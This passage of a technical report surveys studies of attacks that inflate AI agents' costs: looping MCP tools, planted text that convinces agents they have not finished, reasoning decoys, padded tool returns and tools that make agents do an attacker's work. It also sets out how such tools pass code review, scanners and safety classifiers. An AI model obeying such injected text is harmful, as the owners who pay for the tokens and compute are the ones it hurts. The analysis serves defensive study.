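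Lee and colleagues wrote 14 such tools, none of which needed sophisticated code, and spread them over three servers. Some tools required repeated text, and more of it with each call. Others ran the refinement cycle, and the rest added side tasks, such as listing alternative approaches or looking up historical background.

The researchers tested the 14 malicious tools in two settings. One was a general-purpose agent with 100 ordinary tools, drawn at random for each question. The other was Qwen-Code, a coding assistant that developers use in practice, with 44 ordinary tools. They compared each agent with and without the malicious tools, and ran every configuration five times. They used only models with openly available weights, because attacking a commercial service might have broken its terms.

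Token use by the general-purpose agent rose by up to 14.59 times. The coding assistant fared much worse:

| Model in Qwen-Code | Normal tokens per problem | Tokens with the malicious tools | Increase in tokens | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9× | 2.6× |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4× | 27.5× |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4× | 9.5× |
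| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5× | 7.1× |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3× | 10.4× |

Token use grew by the largest factor on MiniMax-M2, but GLM-4.6 used about five times as many tokens under attack. GLM-4.6's factor is lower because it also used more tokens in normal operation. If every token cost $2 per million, the input price in the first section's example, the cost of an average problem would rise from 9 cents to $13 on MiniMax-M2 and from 67 cents to about $68 on GLM-4.6.

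The figure of 142 comes from seven programming problems, chosen because every model could solve them without the extra servers. It is the average token use under attack divided by the average in normal operation. For MiniMax-M2, token use on individual problems rose by factors of 12 to 610. Averaging those seven factors instead gives about 303, roughly double the figure of 142.

Limits on the runs probably also lowered the factor. Lee and colleagues report that several runs were cut off with no output when they exhausted their budgets. MiniMax-M2's runs on five of its seven problems stopped at about 8.1 million tokens and 3,000 seconds, which suggests that they all hit the same limit.

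Whether the user would notice depends on the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models answered about as well as before while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens, so a user might never learn of the extra usage. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, three models' accuracy fell from between 30 and 41 per cent to below 10 per cent, and a user would soon complain.

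Two further tests suggest that the structure of the calls causes the increase. In most comparisons, adding ordinary tools did not weaken the attack. For GLM-4.7 on HumanEval, the increase was 7.6 times with only the malicious tools and 14.6 times with 100 ordinary tools added. Lee and colleagues suggest that ordinary calls between the malicious ones made the repetition harder to recognise. They also tried NoWait, which shortens a model's reasoning by blocking words such as "wait" and "however", but increases of up to 15.4 times remained. NoWait limits what a model writes within a step, not the number of steps, which these tools increase.

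An earlier study, *Breaking Agents*, measured how often loops stopped an agent from doing its job. In 144 simulated test cases, an instruction in the user's request to repeat the last action raised the failure rate from 15.3 to 59.4 per cent. Failures this frequent give the user a reason to investigate. On a real email agent, the instruction worked in 90 per cent of tests when it was in the request, but in 20 per cent when it was hidden in an email. It never worked on a second agent when hidden in a data file.

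Explicit instructions to repeat an action therefore had little effect when they came from outside. Lee's tools may work better partly because their outputs look like the next step in the task. But those outputs still contain explicit instructions to make another call, which a reviewer would find by searching for them.

### Persuading the agent that it has not finished

In most systems, an agent's own model decides when to stop. Some hosts ask the model whether the task is complete. Others, like the one in the first section's example, stop when a reply contains no tool call. Only a few rely on an outside check, such as a software test or a person's approval. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoopTrap* that the first two methods depend on a judgement the model makes from its context, which includes text from strangers.

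Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can only plant text, for example in a web page or a published skill, and cannot change it once the agent is running. The planted text might give a false measure of progress, praise the agent for continuing, or add checks that need checking in turn. They tried ten such approaches on eight models, using 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require tools, and compared the number of steps the agents took with and without the planted text.

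Fixed texts raised the number of steps by an average of 2.33 times. Texts fitted to each model's habits raised it by an average of 3.57 times and at most 25 times. The number of steps rose less on tasks with a checkable answer, such as a calculation, than on open-ended tasks, where there is always more a model could do. The tool outputs were simulated, so these figures show how readily the models continued, not the costs on any real service.

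All of these texts distort the agent's judgement in ways a suspicious reader could spot. An attacker can also keep an agent working without any false or pushy text.

### A truthful tool and an ordinary request

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that rents out software with a built-in agent. Customers pay a fixed subscription, while the company pays for every model call. Customers may propose outside MCP tools, which the company reviews before connecting them. The attacker is a customer who proposes a tool and then writes a request that will make the agent use it, combining two of the five positions described in the first section.

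In the main example, he asks the agent to create a channel in a workplace chat system and post a message there. He adds that the agent should make sure the staff directory has finished synchronising before it ends. His tool reports whether synchronisation is complete. It tells the truth, returns one answer per call and contains no instruction to call again. If x_j is the state of the directory at the j-th check, and g(x_j) equals 1 when synchronisation is complete and 0 while it is pending, then the tool's answer o_j must satisfy

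o_j = g(x_j)

On a quiet system, the first check returns "complete" and the agent stops. But if colleagues or background programs keep changing the directory, the correct answer remains "pending". The agent has already created the channel and posted the message, but it has also been asked to confirm something that is not yet true, so it checks again.

Yu and colleagues compared three conditions. In the clean condition, the agent receives the original task and the existing tools while background updates continue. In the quiet condition, they add the attacker's tool and request, but all background work is complete. The churn condition uses the same tool and request with the status pending. Writing C₀, C_q and C_c for the median number of tool calls in the three conditions, they define two ratios:

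α₀ = C_c / C₀  and  α_q = C_c / C_q

α₀ compares the number of calls under the full attack with the number for the original task. α_q isolates the effect of the background updates, because the tool and the request are the same in the quiet and churn conditions. In one set of tests on the model Qwen3.8-27B, the agent made 4 calls for the original task, 5 in the quiet condition and 40 under churn, so α₀ was 10 and α_q was 8. A reviewer who tried the tool and request on a quiet system would have seen one extra call.

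For these tests, Yu and colleagues simulated the directory with two counters. One program added an update every three seconds and another applied an update every four seconds. Twenty updates thus arrived each minute and at most 15 were cleared, so the backlog kept growing. They then varied the pattern while keeping the request the same:

| Background updates | Total calls | Status checks | How the run ended |
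|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | The agent stopped |
| Ten, then no more | 37 | 33 | The agent stopped |
| Continuous | 40 | 36 | It reached the limit of 40 turns |
| Continuous, but the tool checks only the version it first saw | 22 | 18 | The agent stopped |

The agent stopped when the answer changed to "complete", so it followed the request correctly. It wasted money by asking again and again while it waited.

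When Yu and colleagues ran a similar test with a limit of 200 steps, the agent made 5 calls in the quiet condition and 200 under churn, in all three repetitions. That is a 40-fold increase, but the limit determined its size. The agent made 40 calls when allowed 40 turns and 200 when allowed 200 steps, and it might have continued in either run without a limit.

The largest increase in the study was 93.88-fold, for Claude Sonnet 5 on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. The agent's requests to the apps rose from 29 to a median of 2,722.5. It was allowed only 60 interactions with the environment, so it averaged at least 45 requests per interaction, probably by writing code that checked the status repeatedly. Most of that load would fall on the apps' servers, and the model bill may have risen by a much smaller factor.

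Other results were much lower. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office tasks, the four main models made only 1.4 to 1.7 times as many calls as normal. Across five sets of business tasks, the geometric mean was 19.3 times for Qwen and 4.07 times for Sonnet. In a separate comparison on two tasks, total tokens rose by a median of 8.7 times under churn. Yu and colleagues estimate that this would fall to 1.62 times if the provider could reuse all the input it had already processed, but they did not measure an actual bill.

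The agents passed the original task checks in these main tests, so a customer would not see a failed job. But the checks were sometimes loose. In the chat example, they confirmed that the channel and an associated message existed, but did not cover the message's wording or the state of the directory.

Yu and colleagues also chose the tasks, and for several of them they reported the run with the most calls instead of a median. They simulated the status interface throughout, and they leave open whether a real company's directory would stay pending for long enough. The results show that current models will keep checking under these conditions, but not how many services create them.

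### Why separate reviews miss the combination

The agent reached the limit of 40 calls only when it had the status tool, was asked to confirm synchronisation, and was working on a busy system. With the tool but only the original request, it made four calls and never used the tool. With the request to confirm synchronisation but no status tool, it made seven calls. In a wider test on eight file-handling tasks, agents used the added tool in all 16 runs with the matching request and in 1 of 16 without it.

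OverServe searches for pairs of a tool and a customer request that can pass three reviews. In the first, a language model reads the tool's code and description and must score it at least 0.8 out of 1. The second scores the request for signs that it was written to cause a loop, with a pass mark of 0.7. The third requires the tool to report completion within two calls, but runs it only after all background work has finished, which is the one state where the tool is harmless. Each review can be correct about the part it checks, because the tool is accurate and ends promptly, and a customer might well want to know that a directory is up to date.

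Yu and colleagues then ran 22 of their tools through other checks. Five scanners, including products from the security companies Cisco and Lasso, flagged none of them. A check for mismatches between a tool's description and its code flagged three, and Connor, a research method that examines a tool's behaviour, flagged one. A search for explicit cues to call again flagged none because the tools contained no such cues. A check for output that kept changing without reaching completion flagged the most, six.

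By contrast, code review and Connor caught every tool in a comparison set based on A2M and LoopTrap. The set is a weak test of those older attacks because it held only two tools for each method, and Yu and colleagues had adapted them. Still, the result fits the difference in design, since those tools' own text pushes the agent to continue, and a reviewer can read that text.

The screening results are incomplete. The 22 tools had only 16 distinct texts, and some had already failed OverServe's own reviews. Yu and colleagues had to rebuild two of the research detectors because the original code was unavailable. They also kept no review verdicts for the exact tool and request that produced the rise from 5 to 200 calls, so that case shows the waste but not that the pair would have passed review.

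The review of requests was also unstable. One wording scored 0.60, 0.60 and 0.90 in three readings, and a paraphrase scored 0.40, 0.70 and 0.75. The first wording failed on its median score and the paraphrase just passed, although both led the agent to make the same 40 calls. An attacker who can submit several versions could keep trying until one passes.

Even a better reviewer could not determine the number of calls from the tool or the request alone, because it depends on both and on how busy the system is when the agent runs. The split attack that Arif and colleagues tested between agents escaped filters for a similar reason. To find the waste in advance, a company would have to run the tool and the request together while updates continue, and count the calls. It cannot do this for every request a customer might write, which is one reason to limit calls during the run as well.

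The company can also change what counts as finished. In the last row of the table above, the tool checked only whether the directory had caught up with the version it first detected. That gave the agent a fixed target, and it stopped by itself after 22 calls. However, the tool can then report completion while newer updates are still waiting, which a customer with an honest reason for asking may not want.

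## How repeated calls multiply the bill

An agent that makes 40 calls instead of 4 can cost its owner far more than ten times as much, because the host resends earlier tool results with every call. An attacker can exploit this by making the results longer, making the model write more, or making the agent call more times.

### The cost of N calls

Let P be the number of input tokens in the first model call and T the average number of tokens in a tool return. The first call processes P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and call number N processes P + (N − 1)T. Over the whole session, the model reads the original input N times. It reads returns 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) times, which adds up to N(N − 1)/2. The total is therefore

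total input = N · P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

Zhang and colleagues use this formula to describe attacks through tool returns. It assumes that the host keeps every return in full, that all returns are about the same size, and that nothing else lengthens the conversation.

Suppose the first input has 1,000 tokens and each return has 800. For 3 calls and for 30 calls, the totals are

3 × 1,000 + 3 × 800 = 5,400 tokens

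30 × 1,000 + 435 × 800 = 378,000 tokens

The 30-call session has ten times as many calls as the three-call session but processes 70 times as many tokens. Its last call alone processes 24,200 tokens, more than four times the total for the three-call session.

In August 2026, Mistral Small 4, an inexpensive model, had a list price of $0.15 per million input tokens. At that price, the input for 3 calls costs less than a tenth of a cent, and for 30 calls it costs 5.7 cents. At the $2 per million used in the first section's example, the costs are about 1 cent and 76 cents. These amounts are small for a single session, but a company whose agents ran 10,000 of the 30-call sessions a day would pay $567 a day at the lower price, instead of about $8 for the same number of 3-call sessions.

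### What caching changes

Many providers offer prompt caching. They store their work on the beginning of an input and charge less when the next call starts with the same text. Zhang and colleagues list a price of $0.015 per million cached tokens for Mistral Small 4, a tenth of its normal input price. For GPT-OSS-120B on Groq, a company that hosts open models, they list $0.075, which is half the normal price.

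With perfect caching, the owner pays the full price for each token once and the lower cached price each time it is repeated. In the 30-call session, 24,200 tokens are new and 353,800 are repeats.

| | No caching | Perfect caching, Mistral | Perfect caching, Groq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 calls | $0.0008 | $0.0004 | $0.0006 |
| 30 calls | $0.0567 | $0.0089 | $0.0302 |
| Increase | 70× | 21× | 50× |

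Caching makes the repeated tokens cheaper, but their number still grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Caching can also be far from perfect in practice. When Zhang and colleagues measured it over 20 sessions with each provider, Mistral served 57.9 per cent of the input tokens from its cache, which cut the total cost by 50.2 per cent. Groq served 2 per cent from its cache, which cut the cost by 0.9 per cent.

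### Making the model write more

Output tokens for both models in the table above cost $0.60 per million, four times as much as input tokens. A host also usually keeps what the model wrote and resends it as input on later calls. If the agent in the example writes 1,000 tokens on each of its 30 calls, the output costs 1.8 cents. If the host keeps it all, resending it adds 435,000 input tokens, which cost another 6.5 cents without caching.

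Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it as output but often hide it from the user. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) shows how someone who controls only a web page or a file can lengthen this reasoning. The attacker adds a decoy problem to the text, with a reason for the model to solve it. The model works through the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question as usual.

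The decoys that used the most tokens were easier for people than some that used fewer. Across three models, a Sudoku puzzle took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest on tasks with many small steps that they can check and redo.

They ran the attack on nine commercial and open models, using prepared texts. The results for OpenAI's o1 show how much the increase depends on the question:

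| Questions | Normal reasoning tokens | Reasoning tokens under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, about short passages | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |
| FreshQA, about facts on web pages | 570 | 7,150 | 13× |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× |

The reasoning under attack was almost the same length every time, so the increase was largest on SQuAD, whose questions normally need little reasoning. The model answered every SQuAD question correctly with and without the attack. Accuracy sometimes fell on harder questions. Claude 3.7's score on the murder mysteries, for example, dropped from 80 to 66 per cent.

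Kumar and colleagues later tried the attack on three coding agents, with decoys in skills, README files and program code that they had written for the purpose. Poisoned skills had the largest effect. They increased reasoning by 2.8 times in Claude Code, 4.3 times in Codex and 12.7 times in OpenCode, and the finished programs still passed all their tests. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17 times for coding agents, but its detailed results and its conclusion both give 12.7.)

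Counting only reasoning tokens can miss most of the waste. In Claude Code, the poisoned skill added about 400 reasoning tokens but about 8,000 output tokens, because the agents wrote extra files to solve the decoy.

Newer models were no more resistant. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Three filters for hostile prompts flagged none of the attacks. Having another model reword the retrieved text worked better against a general-purpose decoy, cutting reasoning to half its normal length. But it also removed useful information, and accuracy fell from 60 to 50 per cent.

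### Why a limit on each response is not enough

A provider or host can limit how many tokens the model writes in one response, which caps an attack like OverThink when the agent answers in a single step. But if the limit is M tokens and the agent takes n steps, it can still write up to n · M tokens. The limit also doesn't apply to what tools return. Even if the agent in the 30-call example could write only 100 tokens at a time, it would process at least 378,000 input tokens.

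In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built an attack around this gap. (They are a different group from the one behind *From Shield to Target*, whose first author is also called Zhou.) The attacker runs an MCP server but cannot change the user's request, the model or the agent's instructions, and must wait for the agent to call his tool for a legitimate reason. The tool keeps its name and functions and eventually returns the correct result. The attacker changes only the text around it, such as the descriptions of its arguments and its progress messages.

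The altered text turns a simple lookup into a procedure with several stages. At each stage the agent has to write out a long, useless list of numbers, and the server returns the real result only at the last stage. The model writes each list, so the owner pays the output price for it. A search program makes small changes to the wording and keeps those that produce long sessions. On one set of tasks with Qwen-3-32B, the tuned version succeeded in 80.5 per cent of cases, compared with 51.3 per cent for a hand-written version.

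The evidence is a simulation. Zhou and colleagues ran six models on one machine with eight graphics processors, inside a modified agent program whose tools returned placeholder data. They used 261 requests from a benchmark called ToolBench and 203 from another called BFCL, each of which needed a single tool. They allowed up to 16,384 tokens per response. The BFCL results were as follows:

| Model | Normal output tokens | Output tokens under attack | Increase | Normal task success | Attack worked and task succeeded |
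|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658× | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436× | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395× | 100% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174× | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95× | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88× | 98.5% | 82.7% |

All six models wrote several times the limit for a single response. The last column counts only requests where the agent both followed the extra stages and solved the task, so it gives a minimum for task success under attack. An agent that ignored the extra stages might also have found the answer.

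The widely quoted 658-fold increase is for Mistral Large, which wrote 57,255 tokens under attack but normally answers the same requests in 87. Its increase was the largest of the six models because its normal answers are so short, even though it wrote the fewest tokens under attack. Seed-32B wrote 58 per cent more tokens than Mistral Large under attack, but its increase was only 95-fold.

At $10 per million output tokens, the price in the first section's example, 57,255 tokens cost 57 cents and 87 tokens cost less than a tenth of a cent. Zhou and colleagues counted only output tokens. Their comparison tests suggest a budget of six tool calls per request. If the model spread its output evenly over six calls and the host kept all of it, resending it would add about 200,000 input tokens, or 40 cents at $2 per million.

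The attack also increased energy and memory use. For Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, energy use rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours, a 561-fold increase. The key-value cache, the part of a graphics processor's memory that holds the model's working data for the text it has read so far, is normally less than 1 per cent full in these tests. Under attack, its peak use reached between 35 and 74 per cent, which leaves less memory for other people's requests. When Zhou and colleagues ran harmless work on the same machine, that work slowed by about half on average, with drops in speed ranging from 35 per cent alongside GLM-4.5-Air to 66 per cent alongside Qwen-3-32B.

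Monitoring rarely caught the attack. One filter looked for text that a language model finds unusually hard to predict, a common sign of machine-made attacks, but the altered tool messages were more predictable than some ordinary tool descriptions. Zhou and colleagues also asked the models to monitor their own behaviour and ran two safety classifiers on full session records. Each method flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks, though all often flagged OverThink. The classifiers look for harmful content, which a long list of numbers does not contain.

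### The same attack on a working agent

The simulated agents had one disadvantage that real ones often lack: they could call only the malicious tool. Dong, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Clawdrain*, moved the attack into a skill and installed it in their own copy of OpenClaw, connected to Gemini 2.5 Pro and with real billing. The agent could also run programs and search the web. The user asked for the latest BBC headline, and the skill demanded several rounds of "verification" before it would supply one. The March 2026 version of the paper gives these results:

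| Skill | Tokens in the session | Reported increase | Headline delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 28,000 | 1× | Yes |
| Two stages, short list | 125,000 | about 6× | Yes |
| Three stages, longer list | 190,000 | about 7× | Yes |
| Five stages, longest list | 249,000 | about 9× | No |

The token counts for the two-stage version increase by a factor of about 4.5 rather than 6. Dong and colleagues describe one run of each version, so small differences between the rows mean little.

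In the three-stage run, the model made mistakes in its first two attempts at a list of 1,000 numbers. It then wrote a one-line program to produce the list and reused the result, so each later call needed about 30 tokens instead of about 1,000. This shortcut and the milder demands explain much of why the increase was smaller than the hundredfold increases that Zhou and colleagues found. An agent with a general-purpose tool can sometimes use it to do pointless work with far fewer tokens.

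The same freedom made failure expensive. In the five-stage run, the agent decided that the skill was faulty, then tried the normal skill, searched the web for another source, shut down stuck processes and tried the original service again. The run lasted over 11 minutes, compared with less than 2 minutes for the three-stage version. It used the most tokens of any session in the study, but would have been left out if the study had counted only completed tasks.

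Whether users notice the repeated calls depends on how they use the agent. In a Telegram or Discord chat, they see the long lists go by. OpenClaw's text-based interface can show only the agent's summary, such as a message that it has started the next stage. A scheduled task may show nothing. Dong and colleagues cite OpenClaw users who reported that badly configured automations used 5.7 million tokens overnight. Those were accidents, but they show how long a runaway task can go unnoticed. At $2 per million input tokens, 5.7 million tokens would cost $11.40 if all of them were input.

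A skill can raise the bill even if the agent never uses it. OpenClaw adds the instructions of every enabled skill to every model call, which increases P in the formula. A skill with 5,000 tokens of instructions would add 150,000 input tokens over 30 calls. Dong and colleagues point out this effect but did not measure its cost.

### Padded returns on paid models

Zhang and colleagues concentrated on the other main term in the formula, the tool returns. In the experiments mentioned in the first section, they ran 243 sessions, some normal and some under attack, on six families of models. Their malicious servers used six types of attack. With 13 further runs, Zhang and colleagues had 256 sessions, of which 78 used a model with a list price above zero. The costs of those 78 sessions were:

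| Type of session | What the tool server does | Priced sessions | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Returns similar amounts of padding each time and prompts another call | 16 | $1.293 | $3.404 |
| Changing form | Varies the format and length of the padding | 14 | $1.074 | $2.994 |
| Across tools | Leads the agent from one tool to the next | 3 | $0.359 | $1.066 |
| Delayed | Starts with small returns and enlarges them later | 19 | $0.582 | $0.715 |
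| Long output | Asks the model for lengthy written answers | 3 | $0.062 | $0.808 |
| Adaptive | Enlarges the returns while the agent keeps calling | 14 | $0.083 | $1.368 |
| Normal | Works as intended | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |

The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, 136 times as much as the most expensive normal one. Across all attacks, the median session cost 71.5 cents, about 50 times the normal median of 1.4 cents. These figures are token counts multiplied by list prices, with no discount for cached input, so the actual bills may have been lower. Two of the attack types have only three priced sessions each, too few for a fair comparison with the others.

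The largest ratio in the study, 14,293, comes from a direct attack on Mistral-Large. It is the total input of the session divided by the input of its own first call:

ratio = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / p₁

Even normal sessions on Mistral-Large had a high median ratio, 23.7, because they also send their history again with repeated calls. Dividing 14,293 by 23.7 gives about 600, which is a better guide to the extra input the attack caused, provided the first calls were similar in size.

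A small first call makes the ratio much larger. The 30-call session in the worked example has a ratio of 378. If its first input were 20 tokens instead of 1,000, the session would process 348,600 tokens, about 8 per cent fewer, but its ratio would be 17,430. That ratio is above the record, yet the session would cost about 5 cents on Mistral Small 4. Zhang and colleagues started their sessions with a request of 2 to 10 tokens, although the first input also includes anything else the host sends.

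The agent also has to keep going for the cost to build up. On Llama-3.3-70B, all nine direct attacks ended within two turns, with an average ratio of 22.6, lower than the median of 42.3 for normal sessions. The delayed attack averaged 386 on the same model because its small early returns kept the agent working. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the first two to four turns of 44 recorded attacks, the gap between the more and less affected groups of models shrank from about 4 times to 1.5 times. Much of the difference between models therefore seems to come from how long they continue.

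### Keeping, dropping or compressing the history

A host might avoid the cost of resending history by deleting it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing three ways of handling old tool returns, using 12 tasks and models from two providers, Mistral and Groq. One host kept every return in full. Another kept the newest return and replaced the earlier ones with short markers. The third replaced the earlier ones with brief summaries of the facts, which an ordinary program wrote without another model call.

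Each task came in two forms. In one, every return repeated the facts found so far and added useless material. On Mistral, keeping the full history then cost 35.9 per cent more than deleting it and 30.0 per cent more than using the summaries. On Groq, it cost 22.3 and 21.2 per cent more.

In the other form, each return held a separate record that the agent needed for its final answer. With the old returns deleted, the agents completed only 2 of the 12 tasks on each provider. With summaries, they completed 10 on one provider and 11 on the other, about as many as with the full history. Summaries also saved nearly as much money as deletion. Deleting old returns is therefore a poor defence for any job that builds on earlier results.

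An increase of 20 to 36 per cent is far smaller than a ratio of 14,293, but the experiment measured only how much the same tasks cost under different ways of keeping history. The sessions were also cheap, with typical differences of about a hundredth of a cent. In the formula, repeated returns make up a growing share of the total as calls accumulate, so summaries should save more in long sessions, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this in sessions as long and costly as their largest attacks. The summaries also depended on a program that selected the right facts to keep, which is easier to write for a prepared task than for whatever a user may ask next.

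### Why the headline ratios cannot be ranked

A list of the largest reported increases would put Zhang's figure of 14,293 first and Clawdrain's figure of 9 last. But each study counts different tokens and divides them by something different:

| Study | What it counts | What it divides by | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens in the whole session | Input tokens in that session's first call | 14,293 |
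| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens per request | Output tokens with the normal tool | 658 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Hidden reasoning tokens | Reasoning tokens with the clean text | 46 |
| Dong and colleagues | Tokens in the session's context | The same request with the normal skill | about 9 |

The cyclic tools in the previous section, with their 142-fold increase, add a count of all tokens, and OverServe counts calls.

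The ratios are a poor guide to which attack produces the larger bill. Clawdrain's failed run used 249,000 tokens, which would cost 50 cents if the owner paid for all of them as input at $2 per million. The 57,255 output tokens behind the ratio of 658 would cost 57 cents at $10 per million. The two amounts are close, although one ratio is about 70 times the other. Clawdrain's ratio is low because a normal request to a working OpenClaw agent already uses 28,000 tokens.

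Even one session can have several ratios, depending on what it is compared with. The 30-call session in the worked example processes 378 times as many input tokens as its own first call and 70 times as many as a normal session of three calls. If the task really needed 30 calls and the attacker had only doubled each return from 400 tokens to 800, the normal session would process 204,000 tokens, and the increase would be 1.9 times. All three ratios are correct, and the attacked session costs 5.7 cents in each case.

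Zhang's data show a similar contrast. In 40 sessions on two providers, the agents made four tool calls per session, whether or not they were under attack. The attack sessions cost 16 to 37 times the price of their first input, but 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as normal sessions with the same number of calls, so some attack sessions cost less than normal ones. The attacks could pad what the tools returned but could not add calls, which removed most of their effect.

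An owner can get a more useful figure from the formula than from any of these ratios. Suppose a host allows at most 30 calls, cuts every tool return to 5,000 tokens and starts with an input of 1,000. The most input it can send in one session is

30 × 1,000 + 435 × 5,000 = 2,205,000 tokens

At $2 per million tokens, that comes to $4.41 without caching. The model's output would add to the cost, both when the model writes it and each time the host sends it back.

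## Hidden computing for outsiders and crypto-mining

The padded returns and extra calls in the last two sections cost an agent's owner money but give the attacker nothing he can use. An outsider can also use the agent's resources for himself. He can get the model to answer his own questions at the owner's expense, or he can mine cryptocurrency on the machine where the agent runs code. Ordinary text in a tool return may be enough to get the model to answer his questions. To use the machine's processors, he has to get a program running on it.

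### Borrowing the model through a tool

*LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested tools that do the job they advertise but sometimes give the agent a second job. (*Persistent Billable State*, whose first author is also called Zhang, is by a different group.) In their example, an agent calls a tool to format data for a user's task. The tool formats the data but withholds the result and returns an unrelated question from the attacker. The agent treats the question as the next step of its task, works out an answer and sends the answer back to the tool. The tool keeps the answer for the attacker and returns the formatted data, and the agent continues with the user's task.

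In the paper's notation, a tool that receives the input x should return R = f(x). The malicious version returns

R′ = f(x) + δ

where δ is the hidden work, and an honest tool has δ = 0. The plus sign is loose notation, since the ordinary result and the hidden work reach the agent in separate returns.

Like the tool-server operators in earlier sections, the attacker in this threat model cannot control the agent's model and must wait for the agent to call his tool. He also cannot loosen the restrictions on the machine where the agent runs, but he has his own server on the internet. If the tool runs on that server, the agent's normal calls already reach him. If it runs on the user's machine, it has to contact him from there. It often can, because tools that run in the same program as the agent usually share its network access.

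Each step uses a permission the user has already granted. The tool may send text to the agent, and the agent may think about the text and call the tool again. A rule that lists which tools the agent may use therefore blocks none of these steps. Zhang and colleagues call this "implicit toxicity" and contrast it with attacks that steal files or damage a system. It is still indirect prompt injection as this report uses the term.

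### What the attacker got and what the owner paid

The researchers ran the attack on agents and tools they had set up themselves, not on any production system. The users' tasks came from GAIA and GPQA, two sets of test questions also used in the studies of looping agents. The attacker's tasks came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The agents could make at most 20 tool calls per task. The table gives the results for four models on GAIA, all in an agent program called OpenManus running on a local machine.

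| Model | Published MMLU accuracy | Accuracy on the attacker's questions | Tokens per attacker's question | Change in total tokens for the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 8,888 | +9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.4% | 65.0% | 5,149 | −10% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 75.6% | 5,919 | +24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.4% | 43.6% | 5,994 | −8% |

The average success rate of 77.25 per cent in the abstract is for DeepSeek alone. It is the mean of six results, ranging from 67.9 to 86.8 per cent, from three ways of running the agent. The four models in the table average 63 per cent. These rates count only correct answers. An agent that answered the attacker's question incorrectly still used its owner's tokens, so agents may have done the attacker's work more often than these rates indicate.

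The abstract's other main figure is a resource overhead of 18.62 per cent. According to the detailed results, this is the resources used by the attacker's task as a share of those used by a normal request, not the increase in the bill. Total token use on GAIA fell for two of the four models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the detour, which changed how the agent later carried out the user's task and sometimes shortened the process. On GPQA, total use rose for all four models, by between 2 and 51 per cent.

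At $2 per million tokens, the input price in the first section's example, each of the attacker's questions in the table cost the owner between 1 and 1.8 cents. Most of those tokens were context that the host sent along with the question. The attacker could have bought the same answer for less. If he had asked a model directly, with a question of 200 tokens and an answer of 300, he would have paid

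200 × $2 / 1,000,000 + 300 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0034

or about a third of a cent. The owner loses three to five times as much as the attacker saves, and the attacker needs more than 29,000 answers to save $100. The method therefore pays only if a great many people install the tool.

The stolen answers are also less reliable than bought ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could send the same question to several victims and take the most common answer. If each victim is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two out of three are right is

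p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.68, close to DeepSeek's result in the table, this gives 76 per cent. Five victims would give 81 per cent, still below the model's published 87 per cent, and would together pay about 9 cents for the answer. The real gain would probably be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong.

Zhang and colleagues expect the method to succeed less often on harder jobs, which they did not test. They think it would suit simple bulk work, such as collecting information or filling in templates. They also describe an attacker who publishes a harmless tool, waits until it is popular and only then starts sending tasks.

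### What happened to the user's own task

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack does not compromise the agent's main work, but their detailed results support this for only some agents. They compared accuracy with and without the attack in seven combinations of tool type and question set. The averages below weight each combination equally.

| Agent program and model | Average change in accuracy | Largest fall | Largest rise |
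|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus, local, DeepSeek | −0.2 points | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| OpenManus, local, Qwen | −4.5 points | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| OpenManus, local, GPT-4o | −2.2 points | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| OpenManus, local, Gemini | +7.7 points | 3.6 | 16.7 |
| OpenManus, cloud, DeepSeek | −2.4 points | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Pydantic-AI, DeepSeek | −12.2 points | 25.0 | 8.0 |
| OWL, DeepSeek | +0.8 points | 5.8 | 6.3 |

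According to the paper's text, Gemini lost 8 per cent while Qwen and GPT-4o gained, but its results table shows the opposite. Much of the variation is probably chance. Qwen's largest fall, from 54.55 to 31.82 per cent, would fit a drop from 12 correct answers to 7 in a set of only 22 questions.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the results with Pydantic-AI, a framework for building production agents. Its accuracy fell in six of the seven combinations, in one case from 73 to 53 per cent. Someone who relied on such an agent every day might well notice the decline, but would probably blame the model.

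He would be unlikely to notice the delay. The attack added about 3 seconds (3.3 per cent) to a task on average, and normal task times varied far more than that. For one group of GAIA tasks, DeepSeek took 119 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 122 seconds.

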